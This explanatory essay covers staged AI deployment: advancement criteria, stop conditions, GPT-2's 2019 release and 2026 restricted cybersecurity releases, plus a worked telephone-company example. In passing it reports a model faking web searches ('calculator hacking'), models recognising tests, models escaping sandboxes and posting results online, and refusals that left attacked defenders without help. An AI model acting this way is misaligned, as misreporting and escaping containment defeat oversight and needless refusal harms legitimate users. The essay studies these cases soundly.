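# Staged deployment of AI systems: advancement criteria set in advance and the authority to halt

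## What a staged deployment is and what it requires

In a staged deployment, a developer releases an AI system in steps. At each step the developer limits how much the system can affect, watches what the system does within that limit, and then widens the limit, keeps it or withdraws the system. Software companies have long released new versions this way, and the phases of drug trials are an older model. A company first gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a tolerable dose, then to a few hundred patients, then to a larger group that it compares with patients on another treatment or a placebo. The company writes down what each trial will measure before the first patient enrols, and a regulator decides at the end whether the drug may go on sale.

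Calling an AI deployment "staged" often means only that a small release is followed by larger ones. Whether the stages can stop a release from expanding depends on arrangements that outsiders don't see in the launch announcement.

### The terms, in a canary release

Suppose an online shop has a new version of the program that looks up prices, and its engineers send 5% of requests to it. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, describes a case in which the new version fails 20% of requests. If the engineers had released it to everyone, one request in five would have failed until they found the bug. Releasing it to 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests. That 1% barely shows on a chart of total errors, so the engineers have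 to plot the two versions separately. They can then see the fault clearly, and they send everyone back to the old version.

The hours at 5% are a *stage*, a period in which a system runs with a fixed limit on its users, functions or permissions. *Exposure* is how much the system can affect during that stage. For a price lookup, exposure depends mostly on the share of traffic. For an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, it also depends on which tasks the agent may take on and what it may change. Ten users who let an agent delete files may create more exposure than a thousand who only chat with it.

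A *gate* is the decision point between two stages. An *advancement criterion* is a condition, written before a stage opens, that the system must meet to move to the next. The shop's engineers might require the new version's error rate to stay within a tenth of a percentage point of the old version's over a full day. A *stop condition* is an observation, named beforehand, that ends or reverses the stage, such as the new version failing more than 2% of its requests in any ten minutes. If the new version steadily fails 1% of its requests, it meets neither condition, and the engineers hold it at the 5% stage while they look for the cause.

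*Rollback* means replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. This is easy in a canary release because the old version is still running, so engineers can reroute users to it (*Canary Release*, 2014). According to the same entry, canary releases are harder with software installed on people's own computers and phones, where the developer has less control over when a version changes.

### What tests before release miss

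Google's engineers use canary releases because a test environment never quite matches the live service and tests never cover every situation. Both problems are worse for a language model because users can type any text into it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure at OpenAI, where they work. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Testers probably wouldn't think to write a prompt for this behavior, which the researchers call "calculator hacking", in advance. The researchers instead take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. They compared this method with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts on types of forbidden content whose frequency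 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance. But the simulation's estimate of how often a failure will occur can be far too low. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the released model produced 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one.

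Rare behaviors are a separate problem that better prompts do not solve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would show no calculator hacking about seven times in ten. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of a million. Jones and colleagues' partial solution is to estimate each test query's chance of producing a bad answer, however small, and extrapolate from the queries with the highest chances to a larger number of queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. But the method assumes that the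 test queries resemble what users will ask, so the first problem remains.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best in its family. Williams and colleagues found a clearer gap with GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py".

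It is much less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues measured only their ability to recognise one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Yet an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This evidence does not show that models routinely fake good behaviour, but it does make a clean test result weaker evidence than it looks. Tests are still the easiest way to find a danger before it affects anyone, but they are a poor way to establish that none exists.

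### Three requirements

If some failures appear only in use, someone has to look for them there while exposure is still small, and be able to act on what they find. A staged deployment therefore requires criteria written in advance, measurement in real use, and a decision-maker able to stop it. Removing these one at a time from the earlier example of the shop's faulty canary shows why all three are needed.

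If a staged deployment has no written criteria, the engineers might report that the new version fails more often than the old one. The product team, which has already announced a launch date, might answer that 99% of all requests still succeed and that a patch is coming. Both sides are right about the facts, but nobody wrote down beforehand what error rate would be too high. The outcome then depends on who wants the launch more, which is usually the people with a date to meet.

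Advancement criteria work only if the team measures what they specify. If the rule requires two versions of a system to have nearly equal error rates, but the team tracks only total errors, the average can hide a fault in one version. The deployment then advances to the next stage because no one saw a reason to stop it.

Suppose finally that the shop has both the rule and the right chart, and everyone agrees that the new version has failed, but the engineer on duty needs the consent of the manager whose launch it is. The rollout continues while they discuss it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that monitoring AI systems mainly supports detection and escalation, and reduces risk only if its signals reliably lead to timely intervention. The power to stop is also of little use by itself. A manager who has it but has no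 criteria or data can act only on a hunch, and must defend each stop from scratch.

If the canary's error rate differs too much from the old version's, Google's software pauses the release and rolls it back, or calls a person. A harmful answer from a language model seldom produces an error code, so AI developers will need a person more often. They also face a problem that the same chapter warns about. Criteria that are too strict raise false alarms, and operators who see enough of them start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

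Several common arrangements look like staged deployments but lack one of these parts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as release "over a predetermined amount of time", with gaps for monitoring and research. If findings from those gaps cannot change the next release date, the release is only following a schedule. A pilot with no end condition limits exposure for now, but nobody has specified what would justify expanding or ending it. It tends to continue because only stopping requires a decision, and it can grow into full use without ever being checked against criteria. Permanently restricted access, such as a model that only vetted researchers may use, can be a sound way to limit harm, but it has no next stage that evidence could justify moving to. A staged deployment may properly end in restricted access if the system never meets the criteria for advancing.

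### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version instead, and the other three sizes, including the full model, followed over nine months.

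| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a paper; withheld the training data and the larger models |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; shared the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release so far and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a model for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

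By May the company was calling this "staged release". The stated purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their consequences and evaluate the effects of each release before the next.

Between releases, OpenAI looked mainly for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, consulted security experts, and worked with four research institutions. On the forums, they found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no clear sharing of malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. They conceded that they could learn little from such monitoring about state-backed groups, which they considered the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse.

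OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). In its announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be further trained to generate propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

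OpenAI's statements before each release contain no condition for advancing that an outsider could have checked. In February, it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it listed factors it had weighed, among them ease of use, evidence of use in the wild, demand, and the likelihood that others would copy the model, but did not say what level of any of them would count against release. In August, it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" and added that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change this plan. This comes closest to a stop condition, but OpenAI did not say how much misuse, or what kind of finding, would have been enough.

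In the same August post, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, a figure that might have served as a criterion. Three months later its detector was about 95% accurate, and it released the model. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had never made detection a condition of release. With a written criterion, the company would have had to decide beforehand whether detection mattered enough to wait for. The credibility scores have the same weakness, because nobody had said how large a rise would be a reason to hold the model back. By the definitions above, GPT-2's release was closer to a launch calendar with serious research between releases than to a staged deployment. But OpenAI had little precedent to work from, and Solaiman and colleagues themselves called the need for principled decision-making frameworks urgent.

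Critics also complained that OpenAI was withholding something others could build. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, though it did not claim to have the answer. OpenAI had admitted from the start that some researchers could reproduce its work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A researcher at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing his version, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. The delay was real but lasted only months; in August OpenAI still knew of no public release of a model that size. In May OpenAI had justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model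 partly on the ground that many others could already train something comparable. That is a reasonable argument about added harm, but it would justify moving to the next stage whatever the previous stage had shown.

OpenAI also could not have rolled back a stage, because it had published the model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, and people who had downloaded them kept their copies. At the end of each stage, it could only advance or hold. In 2022, Stability AI tried a more reversible first step with its image generator Stable Diffusion, running it on hosted servers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

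OpenAI also chose its own examiners. Under their agreement, these partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result. That role would not give the board the power to halt a release, which would have to come from elsewhere.

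## Dividing a deployment into stages

OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size, so each stage released a different model. Developers now more often keep the model much the same and limit who can use it, what they can do with it, or what it can change. Each type of limit produces different evidence, so a developer that picks the wrong one can finish a stage without learning what it needed to know.

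An invented example illustrates the differences. A telephone company has built an assistant that reads customers' written requests and changes their records, such as their address, tariff or bank details. In full use it would handle 1,000,000 requests a day. For now an older program with fixed rules does this work and passes anything it can't handle to clerks.

### Ways to limit exposure

In *shadow mode*, a system runs on real inputs but its outputs have no effect. The telephone company would send the assistant a copy of every request and record the change it proposes, while the old program and the clerks make the actual change. The company can compare the proposed and actual changes on all million requests a day, including the misspelt and contradictory ones that a test writer would leave out. But the company doesn't learn what would happen after the assistant made a change. If the assistant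 asks which of two accounts a customer means, the customer never sees the question. Where the assistant and the old program disagree, someone has to work out which was right.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a simulation has to imitate the systems the agent would act on, and the calculator-hacking forecast went wrong mainly because the imitation differed from the real system. Shadow mode works best when a person or an older system already does the job, because the developer can compare the new system's output with theirs. It also suits tasks where a single wrong action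 would do serious damage.

*Internal deployment* means that a developer's own staff use a model for practical work. They use it on long tasks for weeks, and they notice odd behaviour and can describe it precisely. Their employer can also read the full logs. But staff use a model differently from most customers. The telephone company's clerks would write their requests in the company's terms, with the right account number, and wouldn't try to trick the assistant into changing a stranger's record. Internal deployment makes most sense for a product such as a coding agent, whose customers do the same work as the developer's employees.

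A staff-only stage can also harm people outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't aboard.

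Vetted outside users have skills and real working environments that the developer lacks. A hospital's security team, for example, can test whether a model helps with the hospital's own software. Limiting a stage to these users is a good choice when only specialists can recognise a failure, or when a function is too dangerous to offer to everyone. The developer learns much less from such a stage about how the public will use the system.

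Releasing a new version to a percentage of traffic is the best way to learn about ordinary use, provided the developer picks the users at random. The new and old versions then serve the same mix of people over the same days, so a difference in complaints probably comes from the system. The main weakness is that a small share may contain no examples of a rare failure. Fraudsters may also ignore an assistant until it handles enough accounts to be worth attacking. The people in the sample didn't volunteer, so this method suits systems whose failures would be minor and easy to reverse. A percentage rollout can also run on a timetable, without any gate. Google (2026) announced such a rollout, lasting up to 15 days, when it renamed its "Gemini Alpha" programme for business customers "Gemini Beta".

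A developer can instead release a subset of functions to everyone. The telephone company could let the assistant change addresses but not bank accounts. In ordinary software, engineers can withhold a function by leaving out its button. A language model takes every request through the same text box, so its developer has to train it to refuse some requests or add a classifier, a second program that detects forbidden ones. Both methods make mistakes, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. This kind of stage shows how well the permitted functions work and how often legitimate requests are blocked, but not how the withheld function would behave. It is most useful when the danger lies in a few functions that a classifier can recognise.

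Limiting an agent's permissions is often better than limiting its number of users, and it is the right choice when a wrong action would be hard to undo. An agent might at first only read records, then draft changes for a clerk to approve, then make reversible changes alone. Google's agents work under a limit of this kind. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that they have rewritten more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of an operating system, and that the new code is still going through audits, emulation tests and review before production. Requiring approval can also make an agent look safer than it is. If clerks correct 50 bad changes a day, none of them reach customers, and the number of complaints will stay low until the clerks stop checking. The company therefore has to count the corrections and monitor whether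 clerks still read the drafts after the first thousand correct ones.

Publishing a model's weights should come last because, as with GPT-2, the developer cannot take them back. Google Cloud promotes Gemma 4, an open-weight model, as a way for organisations to keep control of their data, encryption and operating environment. The developer gives up that control and can no longer watch how people use the model. In return, outside researchers can examine the model directly and may find faults the developer missed. A hosted stage provides little evidence about what people will do once they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer therefore needs to test versions with the refusals trained out before publishing, and to go ahead only if it could accept the results despite being unable to withdraw the model.

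### Why vetted users are a poor sample

Developers choose early users for qualities that most users lack. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reports that Google aimed its tester programme for the Gemini app at "power users" who enjoy trying new technology. These testers will probably find faults in advanced features that others never open. But they're less likely to believe a confident wrong answer, so they may miss the harm it would do to someone who believes it.

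Vetting early users for trustworthiness distorts the evidence further. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use a model for an attack. A random group of 200 people would probably include no such person, and a group of 200 vetted defenders would be even less likely to include one. The model would then almost certainly meet an advancement criterion of "no misuse among early users", however much it could help an attacker.

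Early partners also get help from the developer. OpenAI, for example, promises that its own engineers will support the firms in its cybersecurity partner programme, including with safeguards and controls. A deployment that works well with that help may work less well for a customer who has only the instructions.

Even a large and varied group of vetted users can't show how often a failure will occur among millions of people who aren't looking for it. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Such a group can show that a failure is possible, and its variety helps to uncover different kinds of failure. Its findings can therefore support a criterion such as "experts cannot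 make the model do this", but not one about the rate of failures in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages. In research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model must go through a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

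Later stages give the model more permissions as well as more users. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring in the first stage, then increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. That order makes sense because a model needs access to do useful work, but it means that reviewers at the first gate have to use behaviour inside a sandbox to predict behaviour outside one.

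OpenAI already had a gate of this kind for Astra, which had to go through what the company calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. It also held back work within the research stage after its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused tasks that could run code or reach the internet and assessed each one before letting it resume. Many stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

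OpenAI has said publicly that it holds these reviews and that reviewers must decide whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". That wording lets the reviewers decide how much protection is sufficient. An outsider can learn that a review took place but not whether the model passed easily, narrowly or only because someone lowered the standard. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, "may" review the decisions, so the post doesn't commit OpenAI to a second opinion each time.

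On 30 November OpenAI proposed a firmer rule for the whole industry. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI offered this as a basis for shared standards, which other developers would still have to accept.

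### Restricted starts: Astra, Mythos Preview and Argon

In 2026 three developers each released a powerful model to a small group of cybersecurity specialists first. All three models could find unknown flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it.

OpenAI split Astra's release by both user and function after judging that the model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access on 3 September and that other paying customers would follow. Users on the free and cheapest paid plans got no access. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a smaller group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for vetted defenders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit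 access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI said it would widen access to these functions once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse, but it gave no measure of calibration and no date. Judging by a later help page, OpenAI appears to have kept Astra's standard safeguards for most Blue users and to reserve reduced refusals for the more permissive Red tier and for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI learned something from the alpha testers that justified this or meant something narrower by "access" all along.

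The general release, by contrast, came under pressure to move faster, which is when written criteria matter most. Many paying users were angry that they had to wait, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout" and promised to get Astra to everyone "as quickly as we can".

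Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April, giving the model only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). It also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. The AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Anthropic's eventual goal was for users to deploy models of that class safely and at scale.

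Anthropic planned no public stage for Mythos Preview, so it set no condition for widening access to the public. The restriction was permanent, and Anthropic was open about that. It had a goal for later models but no test for when they would be safe enough. By September the public could use a related model with more safeguards. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. Fable declines risky cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos is more permissive for vetted defenders and researchers.

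Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes Fairwind as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. Google vets the organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The company said a model this capable needed a "phased approach" and that it was still adjusting the guardrails using feedback from early testers. It said paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, but gave no date or condition for including them.

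Google released Argon to developers and businesses on 13 October, less than two weeks after giving it to defenders. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that the launch followed months of delays and that Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) reports that Google said it had evaluated the model for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads). These checks are sensible, and two weeks may have been enough. But Google named no result that would have delayed the wider release, so there is no stated criterion for judging whether it expanded access too quickly.

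The Fairwind defenders also used a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails that the public version has. Their experience could show what the model can do, and so what the guardrails need to block, but not whether the guardrails work against a determined stranger. Moving from Fairwind to the public meant far more users but fewer functions, so whether exposure grew at this step depends on which danger is being considered.

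### Chosen firms and waiting defenders

Restricted access puts anyone who isn't on the list at a disadvantage. Project Glasswing's members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors when it expanded Daybreak in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. A security company with early access can offer its customers something that a smaller rival can't. OpenAI invites firms to apply to its partner programme, then contacts those whose work it considers "a good fit". Forlini notes that OpenAI also sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The company is therefore deciding who is safe enough to have the model while also choosing which customers to pursue.

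Delay may matter more than favouritism, since attackers can act while defenders wait for approval. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself. The models refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model instead. Other defenders also faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

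OpenAI doesn't deny that refusals can hinder defenders. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replies that these capabilities will help defenders, but that without safeguards they could also make attackers more effective. The company responded to the refusals with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for vetted defenders, and the Blue and Red tiers. Google likewise said in October that it would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

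Another argument for starting with a few firms is that their repairs can protect everyone else. Google says Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. If the maker fixes it, hospitals without access to Argon benefit too. But Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it, and the argument covers only flaws in shared software. Hugging Face needed help during an attack, and a programme that firms must apply to join can't provide that to a firm that hasn't yet enrolled.

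A short head start for defenders seems reasonable, but the case for it weakens the longer it lasts. Publishing the rules for admission and the conditions for widening access would let a rejected firm see whether it had failed a safety requirement or wasn't a customer the developer wanted, though the delay would remain.

### Four stages for the customer-records assistant

The invented telephone company has an easier choice, because a wrong change to one record does limited damage and the old program can keep running. It skips a staff-only stage, since its clerks don't write like customers. It also decides against asking for volunteers, who would tend to be comfortable with new technology. It settles on these stages:

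| Stage | Requests the assistant reads each day | Requests it acts on each day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1% of traffic | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 10% of traffic | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the middle two stages, the company randomly selects customers rather than individual requests. A customer who writes on Monday to change an address and on Thursday to complain about the change then deals with the same system both times, and the company can connect the two messages.

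The assistant's permissions stay the same from the 1% stage onwards. It may change addresses, tariffs and payment details, but it may not close an account or issue a refund. If the company let the assistant issue refunds when it moved to 10%, and complaints then rose, the company wouldn't know whether the new function or the larger number of customers was the cause.

The company also keeps a copy of every value the assistant overwrites, so that a clerk can restore it. This limits the harm from most mistakes, but not all. If the assistant attaches the wrong bank account to a customer's record, the clerk can put the old number back in seconds, but by then the company may already have taken a payment from a stranger.

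## Writing the criteria before the first stage opens

The telephone company has decided that it can tolerate one serious error, such as attaching a bank account to the wrong customer's record, in every 10,000 requests. Suppose the assistant has handled 1% of traffic for ten days. Reviewers have checked all 100,000 requests and found 13 serious errors, three over the company's limit. The company has already announced that the assistant will move to 10% on Monday.

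The product team reviews the 13 cases again. Two involved ambiguous customer messages, one happened during a network fault, and one came from a bug that engineers have since fixed. Excluding these four leaves nine, which is within the limit. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody has rechecked the other 99,987 requests for errors the reviewers missed. Without lying, the team has checked the evidence it disliked more carefully than the rest.

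A rule about ambiguous messages and repaired bugs, written before the stage opened, would have settled the argument. It would also have been easier to agree on, because the sales manager and the head of fraud prevention wouldn't yet have known which rule would help their side. Both would have had a reason to choose one they would accept whichever side it helped.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results causes the same problem. Suppose a team tracks ten independent measures of quality, and a system that isn't ready has a one-in-five chance of looking good on each by luck. The chance that it looks good on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a team that picks its headline measure after seeing all ten will usually find one that makes the system look ready.

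Risk managers in other industries already set their criteria first. In the standard process described by Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept, then gathers evidence and compares it with that limit.

### The parts of a criterion

Almost any result could satisfy the criterion "The assistant must be accurate." To make it usable, the company first needs a measure. It might define a serious error as a change to the wrong customer's record, or a change of address, tariff or payment details that the customer didn't ask for. It then needs a rule for borderline cases. The simplest is to count an error as serious if two reviewers disagree.

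The company also needs a threshold and a sample, and neither is much use without the other. "No serious errors" sounds strict, but a team could meet it by checking ten requests. The criterion should therefore say how many requests reviewers will check and how they will choose them. (How many is enough depends on how rare the error is.)

The observation period has to be long enough for the harm to show. A customer whose tariff the assistant changed by mistake may not notice until the next monthly bill. If the stage lasts ten days, most complaints about such mistakes will arrive after the company has decided to advance.

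People whose bonuses don't depend on the launch should preferably do the measuring. Reviewers should also not know whether the assistant or the old program made a given change, since they may be more forgiving of one than the other. Deciding whether the result is good enough to advance is a separate job from measuring it.

Many results will be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the criterion should include a rule for handling them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training runs. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

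Finally, the company needs a rule for changing its criteria, because some will turn out to be mistaken. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards, includes one such rule. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception would let one company's carelessness weaken another's standards, which is a good reason to dislike it, but at least outsiders would know that OpenAI had used it.

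### Cooper's stage-gate method

Product developers have used gates for decades. Robert Cooper, a Canadian management scholar, described the stage-gate method in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). A company divides the work on a new product into stages, such as building a business case, developing the product and testing it. At the gate after each stage, the senior managers who control the budget meet and decide whether to pay for the next stage. They can approve the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work.

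Cooper divides the criteria at each gate into two kinds. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product is technically feasible and legal, and a single "no" ends the project. Should-meet criteria are desirable qualities, such as market size or expected profit. Managers score these and add up the scores, so a product with a small market can still pass if its margins are high.

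AI developers could use the same distinction, provided they make safety a must-meet criterion. If the telephone company scored serious errors alongside savings on clerks' wages, a large enough saving could outweigh any number of wrong bank accounts. The company would keep the saving, while its customers would bear the errors and have no part in the scoring.

Cooper's main complaint was that many companies hold gate meetings but never cancel a project. Once a project has a team and a budget, it passes every gate, and the meeting only reviews its progress. He objected mostly on financial grounds, since weak projects use up resources that better ones need. In a staged deployment, approving every stage exposes more people to a system that should have been held back.

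Gates can be useful even if they have a long record of approvals, because a careful team may bring only good projects to them. A better check is to ask the managers what result would have stopped the last project that passed. If none of them can name one, the gate had no real criteria for stopping it.

### Criteria for the customer-records assistant

The telephone company writes its criteria before shadow mode begins. All the conditions in this table are must-meet criteria.

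| | To leave shadow mode | To leave 1% of traffic | To leave 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | At most 4 in the sample | At most 4 in the sample | At most 4 in the sample |
| Sample | 100,000 requests chosen at random | All requests from the first ten days, about 100,000 | 100,000 requests chosen at random from the first 30 days |
| Minimum length of stage | 14 days, including a month-end | 45 days | 60 days |
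| Second condition | The assistant would ask the customer a question in at most 5% of requests | Customers write again about the same change at most 0.5 percentage points more often than those served by the old program | Confirmed fraud per 100,000 requests is at most one-fifth above the old program's rate |

A system that makes exactly one serious error in 10,000 requests would average ten in a sample of this size, but it could produce fewer by luck. The company therefore advances the assistant only if reviewers find four or fewer. If they find between five and 15, the assistant stays at its current stage while they check one more sample of the same size. They advance it if the second sample contains four errors or fewer and otherwise send it back for repair. They can't draw a third sample, because a team that can keep drawing samples will eventually get a lucky one. More than 15 errors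 in the first sample sends the assistant back a stage, or back to its developers if it is still in shadow mode.

Checking 100,000 requests at a minute each would occupy about 40 clerks for a week. The company could save most of that work in shadow mode by checking only the cases where the assistant and the old program disagree. It would then miss every request that both got wrong.

The second conditions differ because the company can learn something new at each stage. In shadow mode, it can count how many questions the assistant would have asked. At 1%, the company learns whether customers understood the answers. The fraud condition comes at the last gate, when the assistant handles enough accounts to attract fraudsters. The 45-day minimum gives every customer in the ten-day sample time to receive a monthly bill.

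Clerks who work for the company's auditors, not for the product team, do the checking. They judge one version of the assistant. If engineers change the model during a stage, the count starts again because the earlier evidence is about the old version.

The company sets one stop condition for the two partial stages and for full use. If the assistant closes an account or issues a refund, all requests go back to the old program. The assistant has no permission to do either, so a single case means the permission controls have failed, and nobody knows what else they would let through. The company also considered stopping after three serious errors in one day. But at 10,000 requests a day, a system that exactly meets the tolerated error rate would have three or more on about one day in 12 by chance, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the warning.

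Some warning signs don't show up in any measure. Suppose a clerk notices that the assistant has started telling customers that the law requires them to confirm their date of birth. The error count doesn't change, because no record is wrong. The company's rule for qualitative warnings lets any employee file one in writing. Somebody outside the product team must investigate and answer it in writing within two working days, and no gate can open while a warning is unanswered. The investigator can also extend the stage or add a criterion. Qualitative reports can delay an assistant with good numbers, but they can't make up for bad numbers.

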